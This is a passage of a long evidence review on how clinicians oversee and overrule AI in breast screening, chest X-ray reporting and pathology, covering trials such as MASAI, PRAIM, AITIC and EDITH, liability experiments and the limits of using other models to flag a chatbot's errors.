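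In four of the 11 cancer cases, human readers had disagreed and an arbitrator had wrongly cleared the woman before the AI's flag reopened the case. But the Scottish study has the same gap as ScreenTrustCAD, because three-year follow-up is not yet available for the 1,290 women whom the reviewers cleared.

### Should the arbitrators know which reader was the machine?

Warren and colleagues couldn't hide from the readers in their study which opinion came from the AI, because its boxes were on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper. They point out that arbitrators would normally see the results this way. A programme could hide the source by redrawing the AI's and the human reader's marks in the same format.

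The two-flag results from ScreenTrustCAD are the best argument for trying to hide from arbitrators whether a flag came from a colleague or the AI. If arbitrators give a colleague's opinion too much weight and the AI's too little, removing the labels should help. But the labels are also useful, because arbitrators who know that a mark came from software that can't see earlier mammograms can reasonably discount it if the marked area hasn't changed since then. More than half of Warren's readers also thought the AI flagged too many calcifications, and a blinded arbitrator couldn't correct for that.

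Blinding might also change less than its supporters expect. Radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues followed advice just as often whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. A screening programme could test the effect of blinding by randomly assigning disputed exams to blinded or open arbitration and following all the women, including those it doesn't recall. Until someone does this, I don't think the evidence strongly favours either choice.

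### Warnings from other AI models

A physician using a chatbot usually has no panel to consult, but other AI models could do part of a panel's job by warning her when an answer looks doubtful. In the June 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, accuracy ratings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. Those ratings came with traffic-light warnings of this kind, drawn from three other models.

Such a warning can catch only the errors that the models don't share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

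Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong. A second model, which also gets 50 wrong, checks each diagnosis, and the physician sees a warning whenever the two disagree. If their errors were independent, the checker would be wrong on only two or three of the chatbot's 50 errors, and the physician would be warned about nearly all of them. Now suppose the checker is wrong on 25 of those 50 cases and gives the same wrong diagnosis as the chatbot in 60% of the 25. Fifteen errors would then reach the physician without a warning.

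The warning would still be useful, because it would appear on the other 35 errors. But if she relaxes when she sees a green light, she is less likely to catch those 15 errors than she would have been with no warning system at all. They may also be among the hardest cases for her. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the researcher Sarah Verboom says that radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms about which her team's AI was more uncertain. An average gain of 7.6 points doesn't show how physicians did on wrong answers with a green light, which would be the most useful figure for judging the method.

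Consulting more models doesn't necessarily settle a disagreement correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

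Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were correct 77.6% of the time on one dataset and 91.3% on another that combined several kinds of data. Those models are old, but the range suggests that a hospital would have to measure how often agreed diagnoses are correct for its own cases. Agreement among one model's repeated answers to the same question can be a worse guide. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

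A hospital may be able to reduce the overlap by building its own checkers. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a system that checks commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain. The system runs several separately trained models on the same scan and rates confidence in each result by how closely they agree with the software. Separate training should remove errors that come from one product's training data, but it can't help with a bleed that is barely visible on the scan.

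### The legal risk of overruling the AI

A radiologist who overrules an AI also has to consider the legal risk if she is wrong. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two hypothetical lawsuits. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), one case concerned a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

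The earlier threshold for recalling a patient was *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a miss. If she expects an additional legal cost *L* for missing something the AI flagged, her personal threshold falls to *F* / (*F* + *M* + *L*). For example, if *F* and *L* are each half as large as *M*, her threshold falls from one third to one quarter. She will then order further tests for patients with a 25 to 33% chance of disease, whom she would otherwise have sent home.

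When the AI clears a patient, legal pressure may instead push a radiologist toward clearing the patient too. The mock jurors were slightly more lenient toward a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI than toward one who missed it without any AI, so she has a little less reason to challenge a false all-clear. Whether the AI flags a problem or clears the patient, agreeing with it is legally safer for her. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

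A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors judge the same mistake less harshly if the radiologist first read the scan without the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Reading the scan twice in this way could therefore give her some legal protection when she disagrees with the AI. It is unknown whether it would help when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

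Both experiments used short written cases, whereas most real malpractice claims settle out of court. The results may also have limited relevance to Swedish or British screening, where a panel shares the decision under a different legal system. Panels there dismissed about 95% of the cases that only the AI flagged, so they can't have been very afraid of overruling the software.

Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of decisions. A radiologist may correctly overrule the AI hundreds of times, but the case that reaches court is the one in which the AI was right. Telling jurors the software's error rate partly corrects this. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Figures on how often radiologists are right to overrule the AI, like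 the 96% in Warren's study, might also help, but a hospital can produce them only if it records disagreements.

### What a record of disagreements should contain

A note that the radiologist disagreed is too little to learn from. A useful record would have these entries:

| Entry | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The expert's answer and confidence before she saw the AI's | Whether she is right more often when she feels sure |
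| The AI's answer, score and marked region, with the software version and threshold | Whether its errors cluster at certain scores or began after an update |
| The information available to each, such as earlier images | Whether her advantage comes from facts the AI lacked |
| The order of reading, who arbitrated, and whether they knew which reader was the AI | Whether a different protocol gives better decisions |
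| The final decision, the reason for it and the time it took | Which reasons for overruling the AI hold up |
| What later happened to the patient | Who was right |

The patient's outcome is the hardest entry to complete, because someone has to follow the patients who received no further tests. Warren and colleagues needed 39 months to do this. They suggest another use of the AI, offering some women earlier follow-up or additional imaging. This would also show sooner whether a dismissed flag was correct.

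The hospital should pool the records before drawing conclusions about any one radiologist. At the rate in Warren's study, if a radiologist dismissed 100 of the AI's recalls, about four of those women would have cancer, which is too few to tell whether the radiologist was careless or unlucky. The hospital should also follow a random sample of cases in which the expert and the AI agreed, to find errors that both made.

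De Vries and colleagues already recorded the time and reasons for each decision in Scotland. The reviewers dismissed 53.6% of the rejected flags because the marked area hadn't changed noticeably since the previous mammogram, and another 30.2% because it looked benign. The first group, about 690 women, is worth checking on because Warren found that most of the wrongly dismissed cancers had earlier images. If many of these women turn out to have cancer, reviewers will need to give less weight to an unchanged mammogram. If few do, the developers should give the software the earlier images so that it stops raising those flags.

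## What have hospitals learned from AI that shares or replaces radiologists' reading?

The Scottish safety net gave radiologists more work, but many screening programmes want AI to reduce the number of mammograms radiologists read. A programme can use the software to drop the second human reader, or to drop human reading for the mammograms that look safest. Studies in Sweden, Germany and Spain have examined these approaches in nearly 600,000 women.

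### MASAI: mostly one reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI procedure, in which a program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and the software never recalled or cleared a woman by itself.

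Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the risk score while reading, to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare at low scores and common at high ones should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and look harder at high-scoring ones. In the automation-bias experiments, the same kind of influence is regarded as a danger.

| | With AI | Double reading |
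|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), with 44% fewer readings. The AI group also had 83 more recalls, of which only seven were false alarms.

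The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one. Its designers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial succeeded, though narrowly.

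The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an announcement carried by ecancer, nevertheless says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That figure is the difference between 82 and 93 cases, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.41).

The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but this measure counts only interval cancers as missed. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years without AI. Radiologists would have found some of them at the next screen, when they were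 larger. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and the women were treated unnecessarily.

The types of cancer offer some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), and 58 of the extra cancers were invasive tumours no larger than 20 mm. However, the largest rise among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help show whether the AI mainly found cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, plans to study that round, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

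MASAI can't show how well the software would do alone, since at least one radiologist read every exam. Jessie Gommers says in ecancer's article that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial also removed most second readings, showed risk scores and added marks at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these changes led radiologists to find more cancers. Lång's team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms, to compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk exams with and without its help.

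The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the "extra-high risk" category, roughly the top 1% of exams, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Recalling the other 400 would have increased the group's recalls by about a third. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. It is good evidence that the radiologists held down the number of recalls, but whether they were right to do so depends on how many of those 400 women later turned out to have cancer.

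In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, calls replacing the second reader in Europe "an excellent use case for AI". She adds that American mammograms usually have only one reader, so replacing a reader there would leave no human reader. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Denmark's programme has had similar results with AI-assisted double reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work fell by a third.

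### PRAIM: routine use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every exam, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. Vara's AI software tagged 56.7% of exams as clearly normal, and radiologists could see the tag before they opened the exam. If a radiologist cleared one of the 1.5% of exams that the software rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

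Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled women at similar rates, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM didn't assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer, and an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers did. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which sent a disproportionate share of the easy exams to the AI group. They had practical reasons for switching, such as the viewer's initial lack of a zoom function and annotations that didn't display well across programs at the consensus conference.

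Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists who read them. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The correction more than doubled the AI group's advantage in detection and turned its clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. In a placebo test, which compared groups that should not differ, the same method found a difference of only 0.8%, so it seems to work. It still can't adjust for unrecorded reasons why an exam ended up in one group, a problem that a randomised trial like MASAI avoids. Vara staff also co-wrote the study.

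The safety net's results are easier to interpret. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on exams they had just cleared and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts. In Scotland, it was about one for every 122 flags. The German software raised far fewer flags, and its alert went to one radiologist at a time. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

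Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the exams tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. PRAIM did not yet have figures on interval cancers, so the calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

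### Screening exams that no radiologist reads

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this idea prospectively in AITIC, a Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail. It included 31,301 women who attended routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin image slices through the breast.

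According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, two radiologists read every woman's exam without AI in the standard process, so no one in the trial depended on the AI alone. Each exam also went through the AI strategy, in which Transpara scored it first. A score of 7 or lower counted as a normal result with no human reading, and two radiologists read the remaining exams with the AI's help.

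| | AI strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with no human reading | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that no radiologist would have read. The other 13, more than half, were in exams that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

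Nine of the 11 cancers in the unread exams were in tomosynthesis images. Based on the reported cuts in reading, I estimate that the AI cleared roughly 10,800 mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis exams. That is one known cancer per 5,400 mammograms and one per 1,000 tomosynthesis exams. The two cancers in mammograms are too few to give a precise rate, but a hospital that uses tomosynthesis has more reason to be careful. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that looked back at 30,724 tomosynthesis exams. The study estimated that sending only high-risk exams to a radiologist for a second read could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

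The Spanish strategy led to more recalls. Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the increase was within the trial's own limit. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, and Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, say that the recall rate was non-inferior, while OncoDaily says that it was not. If the trial allowed a relative increase of 5%, as OncoDaily reports, then OncoDaily must be right, because the actual increase was 14.8%. That is about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers found, a much worse ratio than MASAI's 83 for 76. However, the two programmes differ in other ways, and the Swedish one recalls far fewer women to begin with.

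AITIC's design rules out a comparison of interval cancers. If either process led to a recall, the woman had further tests, so if the AI strategy missed a cancer that the other process caught, doctors could still treat it before it surfaced. Both processes would have missed any cancer that appeared later, so it would count equally against both. The first programme to leave these exams unread, as Vara's new certificate permits in Europe, will show how many interval cancers follow.

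### The British trial of AI as second reader

The largest trial of AI in breast screening is EDITH, which the British government announced as involving nearly 700,000 women. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Researchers randomly assign each clinic day to one of three procedures:

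| Procedure | AI's role | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Two read every exam |
| Second reader | Reads after the first human and looks for missed cancers | One reads every exam |
| Triage | Scores the exam before anyone reads it | One reads low-risk exams, two read high-risk ones |

People settle every disagreement, and exams with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. In EDITH, the AI procedures will count as better if they find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and up to two more recalls per 1,000 will be acceptable. The trial uses products from several companies (five, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*) and randomly assigns one to each centre. This should help show whether MASAI's results depend on the software it used.

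According to the registry, the first women were due to join the trial in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), dated 19 May, tells women that the AI is as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram. The first full analysis will come at the end of the trial, but figures on interval cancers will be available only after more than three years of follow-up or another round of screening.

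*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's AI in the background on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites before using it for any decisions. The new cases differed enough from the older ones used in testing that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging an exam. If a hospital skips this step, its AI second reader could flag far too many women or too few.

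### Chest X-rays that software reports alone

Autonomous software has been available for longer in radiology outside breast screening. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. It was the first product to win European certification for this use. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes how a hospital introduces it in three stages. The software first analyses old X-rays to show how many it could have reported, then drafts reports that staff monitor, and finally reports by itself. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has adopted it, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*.

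In the best-known independent test, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark ran ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients. The software classified 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as abnormal, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Plesner said his team found no X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake.

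The comparison makes the software look better than it is, because referring normal X-rays to a radiologist did not lower its score. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that the software could have removed at most 28% of the normal X-rays from radiologists' work. It left the other 72% for a radiologist, along with nearly all the abnormal ones. A radiologist who called that many healthy patients abnormal would also miss very little. Still, this is a sensible trade for software that only clears patients, since an unneeded referral means a few minutes of reading for a radiologist rather than a biopsy for the patient.

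The share of all-clears that are wrong matters more to patients. ChestLink would have cleared about 120 normal X-rays and about 10 abnormal ones in the Danish set, so roughly one all-clear in 13 was wrong, although none of these errors was major, according to Plesner. The error rate would be lower in a clinic with healthier patients. A later Danish study used another commercial program in a way its maker had not intended, and found that it made critical misses no more often than radiologists did, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*.

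How much work the software saves also depends on the patients. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a Birmingham evaluation of ChestLink in which clinicians had judged 37,048 of 82,761 chest X-rays (45%) normal. If the software cleared 28% of those, it would take over about one X-ray in eight. Oxipit gives a higher average, 30% of all X-rays, with a range from 17% to 47% between types of institution. None of these error rates comes from X-rays that the software reported in live use without a radiologist checking them, which are the ones a hospital most needs to audit.

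### Checking or drafting the radiologist's report

Leiden also adopted Oxipit Quality, which reverses the usual roles by having software check the radiologist. After she reads the X-ray and writes her report, the software compares the two and prompts her to look again if it finds a mismatch. "Oxipit Study: 1 in 552 CXR Studies Feature Clinically Significant Diagnostic Errors" is the company's account of an earlier version of this check. At that rate, a hospital with Leiden's volume would have about 42 such errors a year. The true number could be higher, because the check can reveal only mistakes that the software detects. If false alerts are rare, a radiologist loses little by using the check, since she has already committed to her own reading and the alerts concern only a small part of her work.

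Software can also draft the whole report for a radiologist to edit and sign. In a recent blinded comparison, nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray studies and found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's unedited reports and 3.0% of the original reports. A hospital that uses drafts also needs to know how many of these errors a radiologist corrects before signing, and how many new ones she adds. A fluent, usually correct draft gives her the same reasons to stop searching as an unmarked mammogram does.

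### What did the human readers add?

In each design, radiologists kept a different part of their job, and most of the studies were not set up to measure the value of that part.

| Design | What radiologists still did | What the study can show about its value |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two read every exam and decided on recalls | Little, as no group went without a radiologist |
| PRAIM | Two read every exam and a panel decided on recalls | How many cancers they found in exams the AI tagged normal |
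| AITIC | Two read the riskiest 36% of exams | How many cancers double reading found in the rest |
| EDITH | One or two read every exam and people arbitrated | What the second human reader adds, once results arrive |
| ChestLink | Read all X-rays except confident normals | Nothing yet from live use |
| Oxipit Quality | Wrote the report and reviewed mismatches | What the AI adds to the radiologist, not the reverse |

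PRAIM comes closest to measuring the false alarms and reading time that result when radiologists read mammograms the AI has already cleared. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is 94 healthy women recalled for each cancer found, not far from the estimate of nearly 80 in the opening example. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each exam tagged normal, so reading all 154,891 of them twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found.

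That estimate may understate the radiologists' contribution, because the tag could have influenced them. The software also analysed the control group's exams but didn't show those radiologists the result. The control group's radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that the software would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the gap, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is based on 45 cancers and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists. If automation bias is the cause, the usual practice of showing radiologists the AI's all-clear before they check it wastes much of what they could contribute.

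ScreenTrustCAD gives a more direct estimate of what one reader adds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers and AI as the only reader found 2% fewer. Adding one radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 6%. Even when AI was the only reader, the consensus panel still decided which flagged women to recall. The panel probably contributed more than the radiologist's reading did, because it spared most of those women a recall.

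To measure the benefit of having radiologists read exams that AI has cleared, a screening programme would have to assign those exams at random to a radiologist or to nobody, then count the interval cancers in each group. If 10 in 10,000 cleared women developed an interval cancer even after a radiologist read their exams, and leaving the exams unread added the 2.3 per 10,000 that a radiologist would have caught, each group would need roughly 330,000 women to show the difference reliably.

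## What can a pathologist check in an AI's reading of a slide?

In the breast-screening studies, a biopsy usually settled whether the radiologist or the software had been right about a suspicious mammogram. But a biopsy result is itself a pathologist's reading of thin slices of tissue. Other doctors treat that reading as the reference standard, so if software reads slides better than pathologists do, hardly anyone could show it.

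An AI's reading is hardest to check where no further test exists. In the larynx (voice box), no special stain distinguishes invasive cancer from the abnormal tissue that precedes it. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, therefore had two specialists label 115 laryngeal biopsies and discuss the ones they disagreed on. Any error both specialists made would remain in the study's answer key.

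Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that such labels record a professional standard, not a fixed fact about the tissue. The example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experienced readers disagree about borderline cells, and a dataset that keeps only the majority's vote hides the disagreement. An accuracy of 94% then means 94% agreement with the vote. This is a fair description of many pathology datasets, but some of what software reports about a slide can be compared with something other than a pathologist's opinion:

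| What the software reports | Example | What can settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A visible finding | A small cluster of tumour cells | A closer look at the marked spot |
| A finding that another test can confirm | A gene mutation | A special stain or gene sequencing |
| A forecast | The risk that a cancer will return | What happens to patients over the following years |

### Tumour cells that a pathologist can see

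CONFIDENT-B, a trial in Utrecht, tested software that outlines possible breast cancer cells in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to receive fluid from the tumour. The trial compared 100 specimens read with the software and 90 read without it (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*). When a pathologist saw no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory added a stain that turns tumour cells brown, so every apparently clear specimen had a second check.

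Before the stain, pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 mm) with the software and 7 of 14 without it. The software alone outlined 23 of the 24, and the one it missed lay in burnt tissue where nobody could have seen it on that slide. The software had outlined one of the two that the assisted pathologists missed, in the colours for low and intermediate suspicion, but the pathologist overlooked it.

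This may be partly because the software drew about ten marks per slide, mostly around harmless structures such as blood vessels. Assisted pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds over about 12 slides, which leaves less than two seconds per mark. Unassisted pathologists took 6 minutes 4 seconds, although these times come from only 27 readings by two people.

After adjustment for metastasis size, pathologists with the software were 32% less likely to need the stain to find a metastasis. The unadjusted figures were much closer, at 40.0% and 44.1%, because the unassisted group happened to have more large metastases, which are easy to see. The stain was still essential for safety, because even pathologists with the software missed cancer cells, mostly tiny clusters, in 10 of 25 affected specimens until the stain revealed them.

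The sister trial, CONFIDENT-P, involved 82 patients with suspected prostate cancer. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report that the risk of using a stain per detected cancer fell by 45% with the software, which saved €1,700. But the unassisted pathologists were given stained slides from the start, while the assisted ones ordered stains only when they were unsure or saw no cancer. A laboratory could save some of that money just by changing its staining policy. Pathologists were more often confident in their diagnoses with the software (80% against 56%) but no faster, at a median of 139 seconds per slide against 112.

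### Prostate software in three English hospitals

The Articulate Pro study introduced the Paige Prostate program into routine work at three hospitals, where pathologists used it on 1,049 cases. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage in which pathologists locked their reports on 386 cases before seeing the AI's results. After reviewing the disagreements, they changed 21 reports (5.4%) before issuing them. Five of the changes could have affected the patient's care.

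Nineteen of the 21 changes concerned the cancer's grade, which runs from 1 to 5. In 10 of those 19, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first answer nor the AI's. In one case the pathologist had chosen grade 3 and the AI grade 4, but the final grade was 2. The AI's disagreement had prompted a second opinion from a colleague, which seems to have decided the grade. Pathologists sought second opinions on about 40% of the 386 cases. Second opinions on randomly chosen cases might have changed some reports too, but the study didn't test this.

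It is also hard to tell whether the new grades were better. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice*, by the Utrecht group, notes that laboratories have no reference standard for grading, whereas they can use a stain to check whether tumour is present. Patient survival could eventually serve as that standard. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites work by Wulczyn and colleagues that linked an algorithm's grades to deaths from prostate cancer.

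A stain provided an outside check on one of the two changed diagnoses. The pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain, but expected the AI to flag it. The AI did, and after a stain the final reported diagnosis was low-grade cancer. Browning and colleagues conclude that pathologists work differently when they know the AI's answer is coming. If so, the locked reports don't fully show what these pathologists would have done without the AI.

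In the last stage, pathologists could consult the AI whenever they liked:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases needing a stain, before AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases needing a stain, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Mean time to final report, before AI | 163 hours | 134 hours | 303 hours |
| Mean time to final report, with AI | 131 hours | 140 hours | 274 hours |
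| Sensitivity of the AI alone | 99.3% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Specificity of the AI alone | 89.6% | 82.4% | 100% |

The fall in staining was statistically significant at all three hospitals, but the fall in reporting time was significant only at hospital A. The accuracy figures probably overstate the software's accuracy, because the answer key was the final report, which the pathologist wrote with access to the AI's output. A cancer that both missed would count as a correct all-clear. In Utrecht the stain would probably have revealed it, but the English pathologists chose when to order stains, and they ordered fewer. The saving in stains therefore also reduced the evidence about what the software missed.

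Evidence from clinical use is much weaker in pathology than in radiology, where the MASAI trial assigned women at random and counted interval cancers. Articulate Pro compared periods before and after the software was introduced, and the two Utrecht trials were small and not randomised. None of the three measured patients' later outcomes, so they can't show how many people with cancer were wrongly given the all-clear.

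### Predicting a mutation from an ordinary slide

About a quarter of American lung cancer patients are never tested for mutations in the gene *EGFR*, although the result determines which drug they should receive first. Full gene sequencing takes two to three weeks. A rapid test takes about two days, but it misses some mutations and uses up tissue that the laboratory may need for sequencing. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a program that estimates the probability of an *EGFR* mutation from the ordinary slide, with a median wait of 44 minutes.

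Researchers ran EAGLE on 197 new samples at a New York cancer centre without letting the results affect anyone's care. A patient with the mutation received a higher score than a patient without it 89% of the time. Under the proposed rule, patients with very low scores count as negative, those with very high scores count as positive, and only those in between get the rapid test. Positive patients still need sequencing before they start a targeted drug.

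With the widest outer zones, the rule would have avoided 43% of rapid tests. Sequencing agreed with 96.3% of the rule's negative results and 98.4% of its positive ones, close to the rapid test's usual 95.4% and 98.8%. But these percentages combine EAGLE's decisions with the rapid test's, so they don't give the error rate among the roughly 85 patients who would have skipped the rapid test, the figure a supervisor most needs.

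A pathologist can judge whether a sample suits EAGLE, but she can't check its answer by eye because the mutation isn't visible on the slide. When EAGLE gave low scores to patients who had the mutation, their samples tended to be mostly blood, contain little intact tumour or look unusual for this cancer. It was also less accurate on tumours that had spread to other organs. False positives are harder for her to spot, since those patients tended to have mutations in related genes, which may make the tissue look similar. A heatmap would show her that the software had examined the tumour, but not which gene had mutated.

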